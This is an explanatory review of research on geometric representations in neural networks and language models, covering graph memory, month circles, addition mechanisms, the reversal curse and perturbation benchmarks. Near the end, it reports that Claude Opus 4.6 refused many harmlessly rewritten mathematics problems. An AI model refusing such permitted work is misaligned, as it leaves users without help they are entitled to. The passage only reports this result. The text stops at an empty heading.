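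The Clever Hans cheat could not explain the success. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained networks on the edges and only the first node of each training path, so the later nodes could not help. The networks still predicted the first node of unseen paths with up to 100% accuracy, although that node can be eight edges from the leaf.

On the large graphs, the transformer failed when trained on edges in only one direction. In a harder version, where every node after the root branches in two, accuracy stayed above chance but was much lower when the researchers held out whole branches starting at the root.

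### A lookup table and a map

Noroozizadeh and colleagues distinguish two ways of storing a graph. In associative memory, the embeddings are arbitrary, and a separate matrix W records which pairs are neighbours. The score for v as a neighbour of u is

score(u, v) = E(u)ᵀ W E(v),

where E(u) is the embedding of u. The score is high for neighbours and low for all other pairs, as in a lookup table. In geometric memory, the embeddings themselves contain the graph. In the simplest version the score is E(u) · E(v), the dot product of the two embeddings, and it reflects how close the nodes are in the graph even if they are several edges apart.

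A small graph might have a root R with two arms, R–A–B–C and R–D–E–F. A lookup table would store its six edges. A map could put R at (0, 0), with A, B and C at (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), and D, E and F at (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 3). Neighbours are then 1 apart, and all other pairs are farther apart.

| Question | Lookup table | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Is B next to C? | Yes, the pair is stored | Yes, the distance is 1 |
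| Is A next to D? | No, the pair is not stored | No, the distance is 1.4 |
| Does the path to C start with A or D? | Needs two lookups, from C to B and from B to A | A, at distance 2 instead of 3.2 |
| If A–B and D–E were missing from training, would A lead to B or E? | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |

In the third question, a map makes the path task easier because the network can compare the leaf with the nodes next to the root in one step, however long the path is. With a lookup table, it has to learn to chain several lookups, which is as hard as the version with the graph in the prompt. As the last question shows, the map makes the consequences of known edges easy to read but can't supply missing edges.

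In the trained networks, the embedding of a leaf was closer to the first node of its own path than to the first nodes of other paths. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the embeddings at their random starting values, a transformer failed to learn the path task after 50,000 passes through the data. This supports the view that the network needs a map, though they call the result preliminary. They did not alter the map in a trained network, whereas Jeong and colleagues did so with permutations.

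### Why a map forms

A map is useful for finding paths, but networks also formed one when Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained them only on edges. They used the large graphs and four small ones: a star with four arms, a 4 by 4 grid, a cycle of 15 nodes and an irregular graph. This training left nothing to infer, as in He and colleagues' work on complete group tables, yet the networks still arranged related nodes close together. After this training, a transformer could also quickly learn to find unseen paths on a large graph, although its accuracy soon fell again.

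The researchers tested several other explanations.

| Possible reason for the map | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The network has no room for a lookup table | With frozen embeddings, small networks still memorised every edge |
| Weight decay or dropout (switching off random neurons in training) forces it | A map formed in a small network without either |
| A lookup table is harder to find | Training found one in two steps, while a map took 100 to 200 |
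| A map is more compact | For sparse graphs, the two need similar amounts of storage |

These graphs differ from modular addition in how much storage a geometric map saves. An addition table modulo 113 has 12,769 cells, and a circle replaces them with 113 points. A cycle of 15 nodes has only 15 edges. By the formulas of Noroozizadeh and colleagues, a lookup table needs about 59 bits to store all 15 edges in one direction, or 117 to store them in both, and a two-dimensional map needs about 87. The map therefore saves little or nothing, and Varma and colleagues' efficiency account gives no clear reason to expect it.

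Some of this evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The lookup table formed in two steps at a learning rate of 0.1, which was too high for a map to form, so the two speeds were measured under different training settings. The comparison of weight sizes includes the lookup table's matrix but not its embeddings, which weight decay would also shrink in an ordinary network. Noroozizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that a subtler measure of simplicity might explain the preference for maps.

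Training settings also affected which kind of memory formed. On the 15-node cycle, a network with large random starting embeddings and a low learning rate ended up with a pure lookup table. Raising the learning rate, adding weight decay or adding dropout made its memory more geometric.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues favour an explanation based on spectral bias, a tendency of training to keep the smoothest patterns on a graph. Any assignment of numbers to the nodes can be split into patterns, ranging from smooth ones, where neighbours have similar numbers, to jagged ones, where neighbours have very different numbers. On a cycle these patterns are waves, like the frequencies in modular addition.

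To study this tendency, they used a simple model that has only embeddings and scores each pair by their dot product, so it cannot hold an ordinary lookup table. Early in training, the model shrinks jagged patterns fastest. Applied to a cycle of n nodes, their approximation gives the wave with k turns a rate of shrinkage proportional to

2 − 2cos(2πk/n).

For 15 nodes, this value is 0.17 for the smoothest wave and 3.96 for the most jagged, so the most jagged wave fades about 23 times as fast. As training continues, the force on the smoothest patterns drops to zero, so they remain. On the cycle, two such waves give each node its coordinates on a circle. Smooth patterns change slowly along the graph, so they record roughly where a node lies in the whole graph and not only which nodes are next to it.

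The simple model behaved this way without weight decay and with 100-dimensional embeddings, more dimensions than there were nodes. The explanation is still incomplete. The simple model cannot hold a lookup table, so it can't show why a transformer learns a map instead, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues have only a partial proof. They conjecture that transformers have the same bias but mix the map with some associative memory, since the transformers' maps were less tidy than the simple model's.

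### The same function with a different geometry

A network can develop an orderly geometry while memorising. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network's geometry generally does not even identify what the network computes. The paper studies parameter symmetries, changes to a network's weights that leave its output the same for every possible input. Unlike task symmetries, these do not depend on the task.

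In networks with one hidden layer, the parameter symmetries they consider affect the hidden neurons' activity through three operations:

- **Addition** introduces neurons that have no effect on the output, because their output weights are zero or their contributions cancel.
- **Duplication** replaces a neuron with several copies that share its output weight.
- **Scaling** multiplies a neuron's activity by a constant and divides its output weight by the same constant.

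Each operation is also reversible. A small network for XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1, shows how much these operations can change. Its first neuron computes x − y and its second computes y − x. Both replace negative values with 0, and the network outputs their sum. We can then add a third neuron that computes 10x + 10y and has an output weight of zero.

| Input | Output | Activity of two neurons | Activity after adding the third |
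|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| 0, 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 10) |
| 1, 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 10) |
| 1, 1 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 20) |

In the original network, the two inputs with output 0 map to the same point. After the addition, they are farther apart than any other pair, and the geometry mainly reflects how many bits are 1. The network still computes XOR in the same way.

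Theiss and colleagues found the same separation between function and geometry in their own XOR networks, measuring geometry by how similar the hidden activity was for each pair of inputs. Networks with the same function could have almost unrelated geometries, and networks with different functions could have very similar ones. For ReLU networks, whose neurons replace negative values with 0 as in the example, they proved that wider networks allow a larger range of geometries, up to a limit that does not depend on the function. When there are few test inputs compared with the number of input coordinates, as is common with images, a wide enough network can match almost any pattern of similarities without changing its output.

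Requiring efficiency can restore the link. Theiss and colleagues consider the versions of a network that compute the same function with the smallest sum of squared weights, which weight decay penalises. In the XOR example, the third neuron adds 200 to this sum without affecting the output, so an efficient network omits it. For each of the other neurons, the two squared incoming weights and the squared output weight are all 1, giving a total of 3. Scaling the neuron's activity by 0.84 lowers this total to its minimum of 2.83.

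In general, if a network can express its function without surplus neurons, making the weights as small as possible without changing the function removes every feature that does not contribute to the output. Each remaining feature then affects the geometry in proportion to its contribution to the function. If these features are also independent enough, all the smallest-weight versions of the network have the same geometry, whatever their width.

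Even then, one can infer the geometry from the function, but different functions can share the same geometry. For example, reversing the signs of both output weights in the XOR network changes every output of 1 to −1 but leaves the geometry and the sum of squared weights unchanged. The theorem also covers only networks with one hidden layer and does not show that training reaches the smallest weights. It is a reason to trust the geometry more in networks trained with weight decay, but the geometry still does not prove that a network uses a particular rule.

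### Testing whether a geometry belongs to a rule

Geometry can show what information a network has in a convenient form, such as which first node lies closest to a leaf, but not, by itself, whether the network uses that information or whether the information goes beyond the training data. The 15 nodes of a memorised cycle form a circle much like the numbers in modular addition, but this circle does not let the network predict an edge it has never seen. Researchers can learn more by changing the embeddings and observing the network's answers.

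In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to memorise facts that had no pattern. Each of 4,096 subjects had up to 16 random attributes, one for each relation. In a real dataset, a relation might be birthplace or occupation. With trainable embeddings, 128 dimensions were enough to store 16 relations perfectly, whereas the network needed 512 with frozen random embeddings.

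Each trained embedding was approximately a sum of vectors for the subject's attributes, and the rest of the network selected the attribute that matched the relation in the question. When the embeddings were too small to hold all the facts, 78–84% of the errors were attributes of the right subject but for the wrong relation, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. Networks with frozen embeddings made this mistake much less often at similar accuracy, so errors can help show how a network stores its facts.

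Ravfogel and colleagues then drew new random facts and calculated new embeddings to hold them, keeping the rest of a trained network frozen. Without further training, the network answered a substantial share of questions about the new facts correctly. It had learned a general rule for selecting an attribute, while the facts themselves remained memorised. The experiment does not show that the network could infer new facts, because the researchers wrote them into the embeddings.

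## Months, places and numbers in language models: where the geometry comes from

Orderly geometry also forms in large language models, which learn from ordinary text instead of an artificial table or graph. A model's activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input. The twelve months lie on a circle in these activations, and historical years lie along a curve. A simple formula can recover a city's latitude and longitude from the activations. The month circle could be part of a rule for adding months, like the circles in modular addition, or could come from the way people write about months.

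### Circles, curves and maps from word counts

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the geometry to the statistics of text. They compared Gemma 2 2B, a language model with two billion weights, with word embeddings from a much simpler model. The simpler model learned only from how often pairs of words appear near each other in 3.37 million Wikipedia articles. In both models, the months formed a circle and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open, rippled curve. The simpler model was never trained to answer questions about dates, so the circle can form without training in calendar arithmetic.

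One explanation for this geometry starts from a symmetry in the word counts. How often two months occur together depends, to a good approximation, only on how many months apart they are. A task symmetry instead concerns which answers are correct.

Let P(i, j) be the share of nearby word pairs that consist of words i and j, and let P(i) and P(j) be the shares of the single words. The association between the two words is

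M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / (½ × (P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))).

The association between two words is zero if they occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they do so more often. Training arranges the words' embeddings so that their dot product approximates this association.

For the months, write C(d) for the association between two months that are d months apart, counting the shorter way round the year. The table of associations then has twelve rows with the same entries, each shifted one place from the row above. A table like this splits into waves, as the similarities did in Perin and Deny's ring of images. The wave that makes k turns in a year has the strength

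λₖ = C(0) + 2C(1)cos(30°k) + 2C(2)cos(60°k) + … + 2C(5)cos(150°k) + C(6)cos(180°k).

For each k from 1 to 5, a cosine wave and a sine wave share this strength. Together they give month number m the coordinates √λₖ × cos(30°km) and √λₖ × sin(30°km), up to a constant factor, so the months lie on a circle. The wave with k = 0 gives every month the same coordinate, so it doesn't affect the shape.

As an example, suppose C(0) is 1 and the association halves with every extra month of separation.

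| Turns in a year (k) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 1.98 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Radius compared with the largest circle | 1 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.43 |

The largest circle has the months in calendar order, and the smaller ones add ripples. The symmetry guarantees the waves, but the calendar order also depends on neighbouring months being the most strongly associated. If all pairs of different months were equally associated, the months would all be the same distance apart.

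In Wikipedia, the association falls off roughly exponentially with the interval. The shapes that Karkada and colleagues calculated from this closely matched those in both models. "May" was an exception in the word embeddings because it is also a verb, but Gemma can use the context to separate the two meanings.

Years do not wrap around, so the same reasoning gives an open curve. The curve has kinks at the two world wars because the many articles about those years weaken the symmetry. For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues assumed that the association between two states depends only on their distance on the map. The strongest patterns then vary slowly across the country, as they did in the models. A weighted sum of a few such patterns is enough to estimate a place's coordinates, so recovering a map from a model's activations does not show that the model reasons about geography.

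### Removing the pairs of months

Karkada and colleagues then tested whether the circle depends on months occurring together. Their abstract describes this as removing all sentences that contain two months, but in the experiment they edited the table of associations for 25,000 words. They set the association between every pair of months to zero, the value expected by chance, and calculated new embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products of their embeddings nearly matched the deleted associations.

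The circle survived because many other words depend on the season. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" appears more often near "August". The embeddings have far fewer dimensions than there are words, so they mainly keep strong patterns that many words share. In the researchers' mathematical model, the yearly wave strengthens in proportion to the number of seasonal words, whereas the deletion changes only 144 entries. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

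The embeddings had in effect predicted associations that were missing from their data. This resembles generalisation, but they predicted how often words occur together, not the answers to questions about months. Karkada and colleagues also did not retrain a language model on edited text, so for Gemma, the evidence that the circle comes from word counts is that its shape matches the one predicted from those counts.

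### Chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, October 2026) extended the explanation to other groups. It proves that if a group can rearrange a set of words without changing the associations between them, the coordinates of the embeddings are entries from the group's irreducible representations. For the months, these entries are the waves described above.

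Storan and colleagues' non-abelian example uses the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. Transposing a chord moves all its notes by the same number of semitones, and inverting a major chord turns it into a minor one. Together these changes form a group of 24 elements. When they averaged the associations to make them exactly symmetric, the resulting table had only 19 different values but still explained 82% of the variation in the original. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close to 82%.

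The strongest pattern in the chord embeddings was the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory that places chords seven semitones apart next to each other. This is the wave with k = 5. It turns by 150° per semitone, so seven semitones come to 1,050°, which is 30° short of three full turns. A symmetry with twelve steps can therefore produce a circle in a different order, depending on which pairs occur together most often.

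Storan and colleagues also studied 188 stars and constellations, which Berdnikov and Liokumovich had found arranged on a sphere inside language models. On a sphere, the counterparts of waves are called spherical harmonics. The three smoothest ones give a point's position on the sphere, and the theory predicts that finer ones follow in order. Storan and colleagues found this order in five of seven models. In Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion weights, the angle between two objects in the sky explained 49% of the variation in how similar their activations were.

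To test whether text could be the source, they made word embeddings from four stargazing guides totalling 131,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They compared the resulting positions with the real sky, using a score on which 1 is a perfect match.

| Source of the positions | Average match with the sky | Match after shuffling the objects |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| Four stargazing guides | 0.55 | 0.22 |

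In simulations, the word embeddings needed roughly 32 to 64 times as much text to match the sky as well as Mistral does. However, the researchers had picked these guides from 24 astronomy books because objects close together in the sky tended to be mentioned together in them. The result shows that some books contain enough information to produce a sphere, but not that Mistral's sphere came from such books. In a general Wikipedia sample 130 times larger, they found no relation between position in the sky and word counts.

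### Waves in the embeddings of numbers

Some geometry from word counts lacks the information it seems to contain. Language models' embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 have strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which suggest that the models encode whether a number is even and its last digit. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found these waves in every model they examined, including Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3. They also found the waves in a plain list of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

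Fu and colleagues trained several networks with about 300 million weights on 10 billion tokens of text. They fitted a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a network's embeddings. The probe scores below are for the last digit, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). An LSTM is an older type of network that reads text one token at a time.

| Network and training text | Wave with period 10 | Probe score |
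|---|---|---|
| Transformer, ordinary text | Yes | 85 |
| Transformer, numbers swapped between passages | Yes | 29 |
| Transformer, every number replaced at random with the same overall frequencies | Yes | About 0 |
| LSTM, ordinary text | Yes, and stronger | About 0 |

A wave with period 10 shows that the average embedding differs between numbers with different last digits. But numbers that share a last digit can be so spread out that the ten groups overlap and no simple classifier can separate them. Fu and colleagues prove that the wave is necessary but not sufficient for the probe to succeed. The random replacement shows that number frequencies alone can produce the wave, while the probe's ability to read the last digit also depends on which words and other numbers appear nearby.

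A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information. A circle in the model's representations can come from word counts, in which case it is evidence of a symmetry in the text. If intervening on the circle changes the answers as predicted, that is evidence that the model computes with it.

### Interventions on addition

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested this for numbers in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They further trained GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. It then answered 99.74% of held-out questions correctly. They removed either the slow or the fast waves from the outputs of its attention layers and of its MLP layers (the layers that process each token separately).

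| Layers changed | Accuracy without slow waves | Accuracy without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | 5.9% | 27.1% |
| Attention layers only | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP layers only | 35.9% | 98.1% |

Without the slow waves in the MLP layers, the model was often wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without the fast waves in the attention layers, its errors were smaller than 6. The slow waves therefore give the approximate size of the answer, and the fast waves determine exact properties such as whether it is even.

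When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture on addition from scratch, the model did not develop the fast waves but still answered 94.44% of held-out questions correctly. Its wrong answers were often off by one, as one would expect from a model that only estimates the size of the answer. A network can therefore generalise fairly well without this geometry.

Embeddings learned from text can make exact addition easier to learn. GPT-2-small, a model with 124 million weights, reached 53.95% accuracy when trained from scratch, but 100% in all five runs when given number embeddings from a model already trained on text. These embeddings contain more than waves, so the experiment does not show that the waves alone made the difference. Fu and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary text learned to add long numbers much faster than one trained on text with randomly replaced numbers,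 even though both models had the waves.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three language models without training them further on addition. They described each number from 0 to 99 as a point on a generalised helix, made up of a straight line and circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. In their account, the model combines the helices of the two numbers into the helix of their sum and then reads the answer from it, much like the Clock method in small networks.

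They tested this by activation patching, which replaces part of a network's activity on one question with activity from another. In the sum 12 + 30, for example, they could replace the activity for 12 with the helix point for 47 and measure how much the score for 77 rose. In GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, the helix raised the score by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for copying the complete activity. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. Deleting the helix harmed the model's answers about as much as deleting all the activity for that number.

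GPT-J answered 80.5% of the sums correctly. When it gave a wrong number, the number was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. The helix helps explain these errors, because numbers that differ by 10 share the same points on the circles of periods 2, 5 and 10, and only the line and the circle of period 100 distinguish them. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether the model was failing to carry a digit, but answers that were 10 too low were no more common in sums that required carrying.

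The circles may also make addition more reliable. On sums with answers below 100, the researchers got fewer than 20% right using only a straight line fitted to GPT-J's number representations, while GPT-J got more than 80% right. Small errors in position matter less on a circle of period 10, where neighbouring numbers are 36° apart.

They could not isolate the step in which GPT-J combines the two helices. Their evidence is weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, which answered 98.0% of the sums correctly but may also use other methods.

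### How Llama adds months

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B answers a question such as "What month is six months after August?" by first adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 into February. It does not make a half turn around the month circle, although that would also lead from August to February.

The researchers identified the part of the model's activity that carries the sum and copied it between questions. When they copied it from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered February. Such transfers worked about as often as the model normally answers month questions correctly. When they copied from month questions into ordinary sums, the model gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. Sums of 3 and 15 led to different numbers, although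 both stand for March and would be the same point on a month circle.

The model used the same mechanism for days of the week, hours and ordinary numbers. Feucht and colleagues traced much of it to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. These neurons work with circles of periods such as 2, 5 and 10, but not 12. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other MLP neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%.

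Llama has a month circle at the month's name in the question, but a circle for the answer appears only in layers 22 to 25, after the model has calculated the sum. The circle and a correct answer, without this evidence about timing, would have suggested the wrong algorithm.

The late circle can still influence the answer. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) changed Llama's activity at layer 28 during questions about days of the week. When they moved the activity along the circle from one day to another, the most likely answer passed through the days in between, but when they moved it in a straight line across the circle, the answer jumped between days that are not neighbours. The model had already done the addition by this layer, so the experiment shows that the circle affects how the model expresses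 the answer, not that the model adds by moving around the circle.

It is less clear that the model uses the points between two days. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved Llama's activity at layer 2 around the weekday circle in equal steps. The activity in later layers and the model's predictions changed little near each day and quickly between days, which suggests seven separate states arranged in a circle. In ordinary text, the activity for weekday names also clustered around the seven days, with little in between.

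Gupta and colleagues found little evidence that the spaces between days on the circle represent the time of day, with Monday evening closer to Tuesday. Stating a time moved a day by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Moving the model's activity along the circle barely changed the hour it predicted in sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activity in a different direction, which the researchers derived from the difference between late and early times, shifted the predicted time by one to two hours.

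All these interventions used models with at most eight billion weights, and Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama 3.1 8B in detail. Larger models may add months differently.

Llama's errors also fit the two-step method. For intervals of up to one full cycle, it answered 82% of questions about months correctly, 92% about weekdays and 97% about hours. Most errors were on questions that go past the end of the cycle, such as two months after December. Passing December would need no extra step on a month circle, but a model that first calculates 14 still has to convert it into February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the sum from month questions that Llama had answered wrongly into ordinary addition, the model produced the correct sum in 63% of cases, so it had often added correctly and then failed to find the right month.

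## Testing language models with equivalent versions of a problem

Feucht and colleagues needed Llama's activations to find out how it adds months. Companies that sell access to a model usually let outsiders see only its answers, but outsiders can still test the model by asking it two versions of the same question and comparing the answers.

The symmetries of a task determine which versions of a problem to compare. Renaming the people in a word problem leaves the right answer unchanged, while changing the numbers alters it in a calculable way. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) lists five changes that preserve the answer to a mathematics problem: rephrasing it, renaming its variables, moving it to a different subject, adding irrelevant information and adding typing errors. A model that has learned the rule should solve every version, while one that has memorised a single version may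 fail on the others. Neither result is conclusive by itself, as two well-known tests show.

### Facts learned in one direction

If A is B, then B is A. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models apply this symmetry to facts they learn in training. They invented celebrities and gave each one a unique description, such as having directed a certain film. They then trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, on three groups of these facts. The name always came first in one group, the description always came first in another, and the third used both orders so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings.

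| Order in training | Correct when asked in the same order | Correct when asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

After learning a fact with the name first, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one when prompted with only the description. Changing the model size or using a much larger training set did not help.

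Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap with real facts. GPT-4 could name a parent of a well-known person 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 parent-child pairs. It could name the child when given the parent in only 33% of these pairs. The two percentages understate the gap, because GPT-4 had already named the parent correctly in every pair. But the reverse question may also be harder because a parent can have several children, and because GPT-4 may have been trained to avoid giving out information about private individuals. The researchers found the same asymmetry in Llama 1 models without such training, but they did not know what text any of these models had seen. The invented celebrities are better evidence because the researchers wrote every sentence about them.

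Models could use the symmetry to reverse a fact given in the prompt, but not one stored in their weights.

### Why the reverse direction stays empty

Language models learn to predict the next word. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that a sentence of the form "A is B" trains the model to produce B after A. Answering the reverse question, however, requires it to produce A after B.

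*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed this in a one-layer transformer. The model in effect keeps a table of scores, one for each pairing of a name in the question with a possible answer. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises the score for the answer Bob when the question names Alice. Ma and colleagues proved that if the model sees only such sentences, it gives all the possible wives the same score when asked to name Bob's wife.

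They also proved that adding sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" solves the problem in this model, although these sentences contain no information about who is married to whom. This works because training leads towards small weights. The model produces its table by multiplying two matrices, and some tables can be produced with smaller weights than others. A simplified calculation for one couple shows the effect. It sets to 1 every score that the training sentences require, then compares the smallest possible sum of squared weights with and without the reverse entry.

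| Training sentences | Entry from Bob to Alice is 0 | Entry from Bob to Alice is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Husbands only | 2 | 4 |
| Husbands and identities | 4.47 | 4 |

When the training data contains only the husbands, storing the reverse fact takes extra weight. When the identities are added, three of the four entries in the table are already 1, and setting the fourth to 1 as well makes the table simpler and reduces the weight it needs. The name in the question then gives "Bob" and "Alice" the same score, and the word "wife" gives "Alice" the higher total.

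Ma and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.2 1B, a model with one billion weights, using 100 made-up couples. Trained on husbands alone, the model got almost no reversed questions right, but with the extra sentences it got about half right. Accuracy depended strongly on the strength of weight decay. It was 12% at 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45.

The plain identity sentences failed in this larger model, so the researchers had to write "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeat each husband fact six times. This wording already trains the model to answer a question about a wife with "Alice", so it is closer to a reversed example than the theory suggests. The model first learned to repeat the name after "wife of", answering that Bob's wife is Bob. It eventually answered nearly all the reversed questions correctly when the names were single tokens, but only about 10% when they were three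 tokens long.

### One fact stored twice

Other remedies train the model in both directions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) used every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, while keeping names intact. Another approach is to hide parts of a sentence and train the model to fill them in from the words on both sides.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examines what a network has learned when training with hidden words enables it to recall facts in reverse. One of the datasets links 1,000 invented entities through 20 relations. The researchers trained networks on both directions of most facts, to show them that the relations are reversible, but gave 200 facts in only one direction and tested the other. They compared two ways of hiding words. In one, the network sees the words on both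 sides of the gap. In the other, an ordinary next-word model reads a copy of the sentence with gaps before it predicts the complete sentence.

| Dataset | Words on both sides visible | Next-word model with a gapped copy | Either method, never hiding the first name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 invented entities | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons with nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

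Ordinary next-word training scored near 0%, including on Gemma 3 4B, a model from 2025. The last column shows why the other methods work. Hiding A in "A is B" trains the network to predict A from B, so it practises the reverse question even though the reversed sentence was never in its training data.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the networks' activity on the two directions of a fact and found that the patterns remained far apart. A simple classifier could not distinguish the activity difference between a fact and its reverse from the activity difference between that fact and certain other facts. These results are consistent with the networks storing the two directions as separate entries, although the classifier could have missed a more complicated link between them. A network can therefore pass a symmetry test without storing one shared record of the fact.

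### School mathematics with new numbers

The second test changes the numbers in a problem. GSM8K is a collection of school mathematics problems that developers often use to evaluate language models. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates whose names and numbers could be changed. They generated 50 versions of each, 5,000 in total, and tested 25 models. They also made a harder set by adding a statement that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

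| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42.0% | 30.5% | 10.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names made less difference than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some models had seen the original problems in training. They concluded that the models probably imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. Their table shows a small rise for o1-mini on the new versions, although they write that all models do worse on them. Some figures in the table may be errors, because Llama 3 8B and its instruction-tuned variant have identical scores on the new versions but scored 61% and 74% on the originals.

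Average accuracy does not show whether a model treats the versions of a problem alike, but the published figures allow an estimate. Each of the 50 test sets contained one version of every problem, and Phi-3.5-mini's score had a standard deviation of 3.38 points across them. If the model solves a random version of a problem with probability p, that problem contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the number of correct answers. The chance that it gets one of two versions right and the other wrong is 2p(1 − p). Averaged over the 100 problems, this chance is therefore about

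2 × 3.38² / 100 = 23%.

The figure would be zero for a model that always got all versions of a problem right or all of them wrong, and 29% for a model with Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy whose errors were unrelated to the problem. Most of Phi-3.5-mini's errors therefore depended on the version and not just on the problem. The same calculation gives 7% for GPT-4o, compared with a maximum of about 10% at its accuracy.

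### When a model fails for another reason

Changing the numbers can also make the arithmetic harder. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) found that numbers in the new versions tended to be larger than in the originals. They retested 20 of the open models with a statistical method that accounts for some problems being harder than others. Only eight showed a significant change in accuracy, and in four of those the change was no longer significant once they accounted for the size of the numbers.

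The remaining differences had several likely causes. Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model wrote a program to do the arithmetic, which suggests it was weak at calculation. Gemma 2B improved when the prompt's format made it list the given quantities first, so it may have been losing track of what each number referred to. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except that the models repeated patterns from their training data.

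A change that is not statistically significant may still be real. With only 100 original problems, an accuracy of 85% is uncertain by about plus or minus seven percentage points. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their results would also not be significant under a test that accounts for this uncertainty. Długosz and colleagues tested only older models with fewer than 30 billion weights.

Some problems with irrelevant statements may mislead people as well as models, because people tend to assume that a question mentions a detail for a reason. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of them are smaller than average. Llama 3 8B and o1-mini both wrongly subtracted the five from the total. Giving the same versions to people would provide a human baseline.

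Newer tests keep the numbers the same. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) rewrites problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways that also preserve the answer, such as reversing the letters of every word or alternating the words of two problems. The prompt always explains how to recover the original text. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro performed well under most of these changes, while models with downloadable weights had average accuracy drops of up to 54%. Claude Opus 4.6 also lost accuracy, but largely because it refused to answer many of the altered prompts, and refusals count as wrong answers even though they don't measure mathematical ability.

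A model must decode these rewrites as well as solve them, so a failure may come from the decoding rather than the mathematics. Golikov and colleagues therefore also gave the models several unaltered problems in a row and scored only the last one. The open models still became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew, which suggests that their working on those problems interfered with the last one.

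*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reuses the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic. It cites a 2024 experiment in which changing the order of the premises lowered accuracy by more than 30%. In its own tests, stronger models mostly handled changes of format and wording, and only GPT-4o-mini's accuracy collapsed when the researchers added irrelevant context. The early results are therefore a poor guide to what later models can do.

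### When a model passes for another reason

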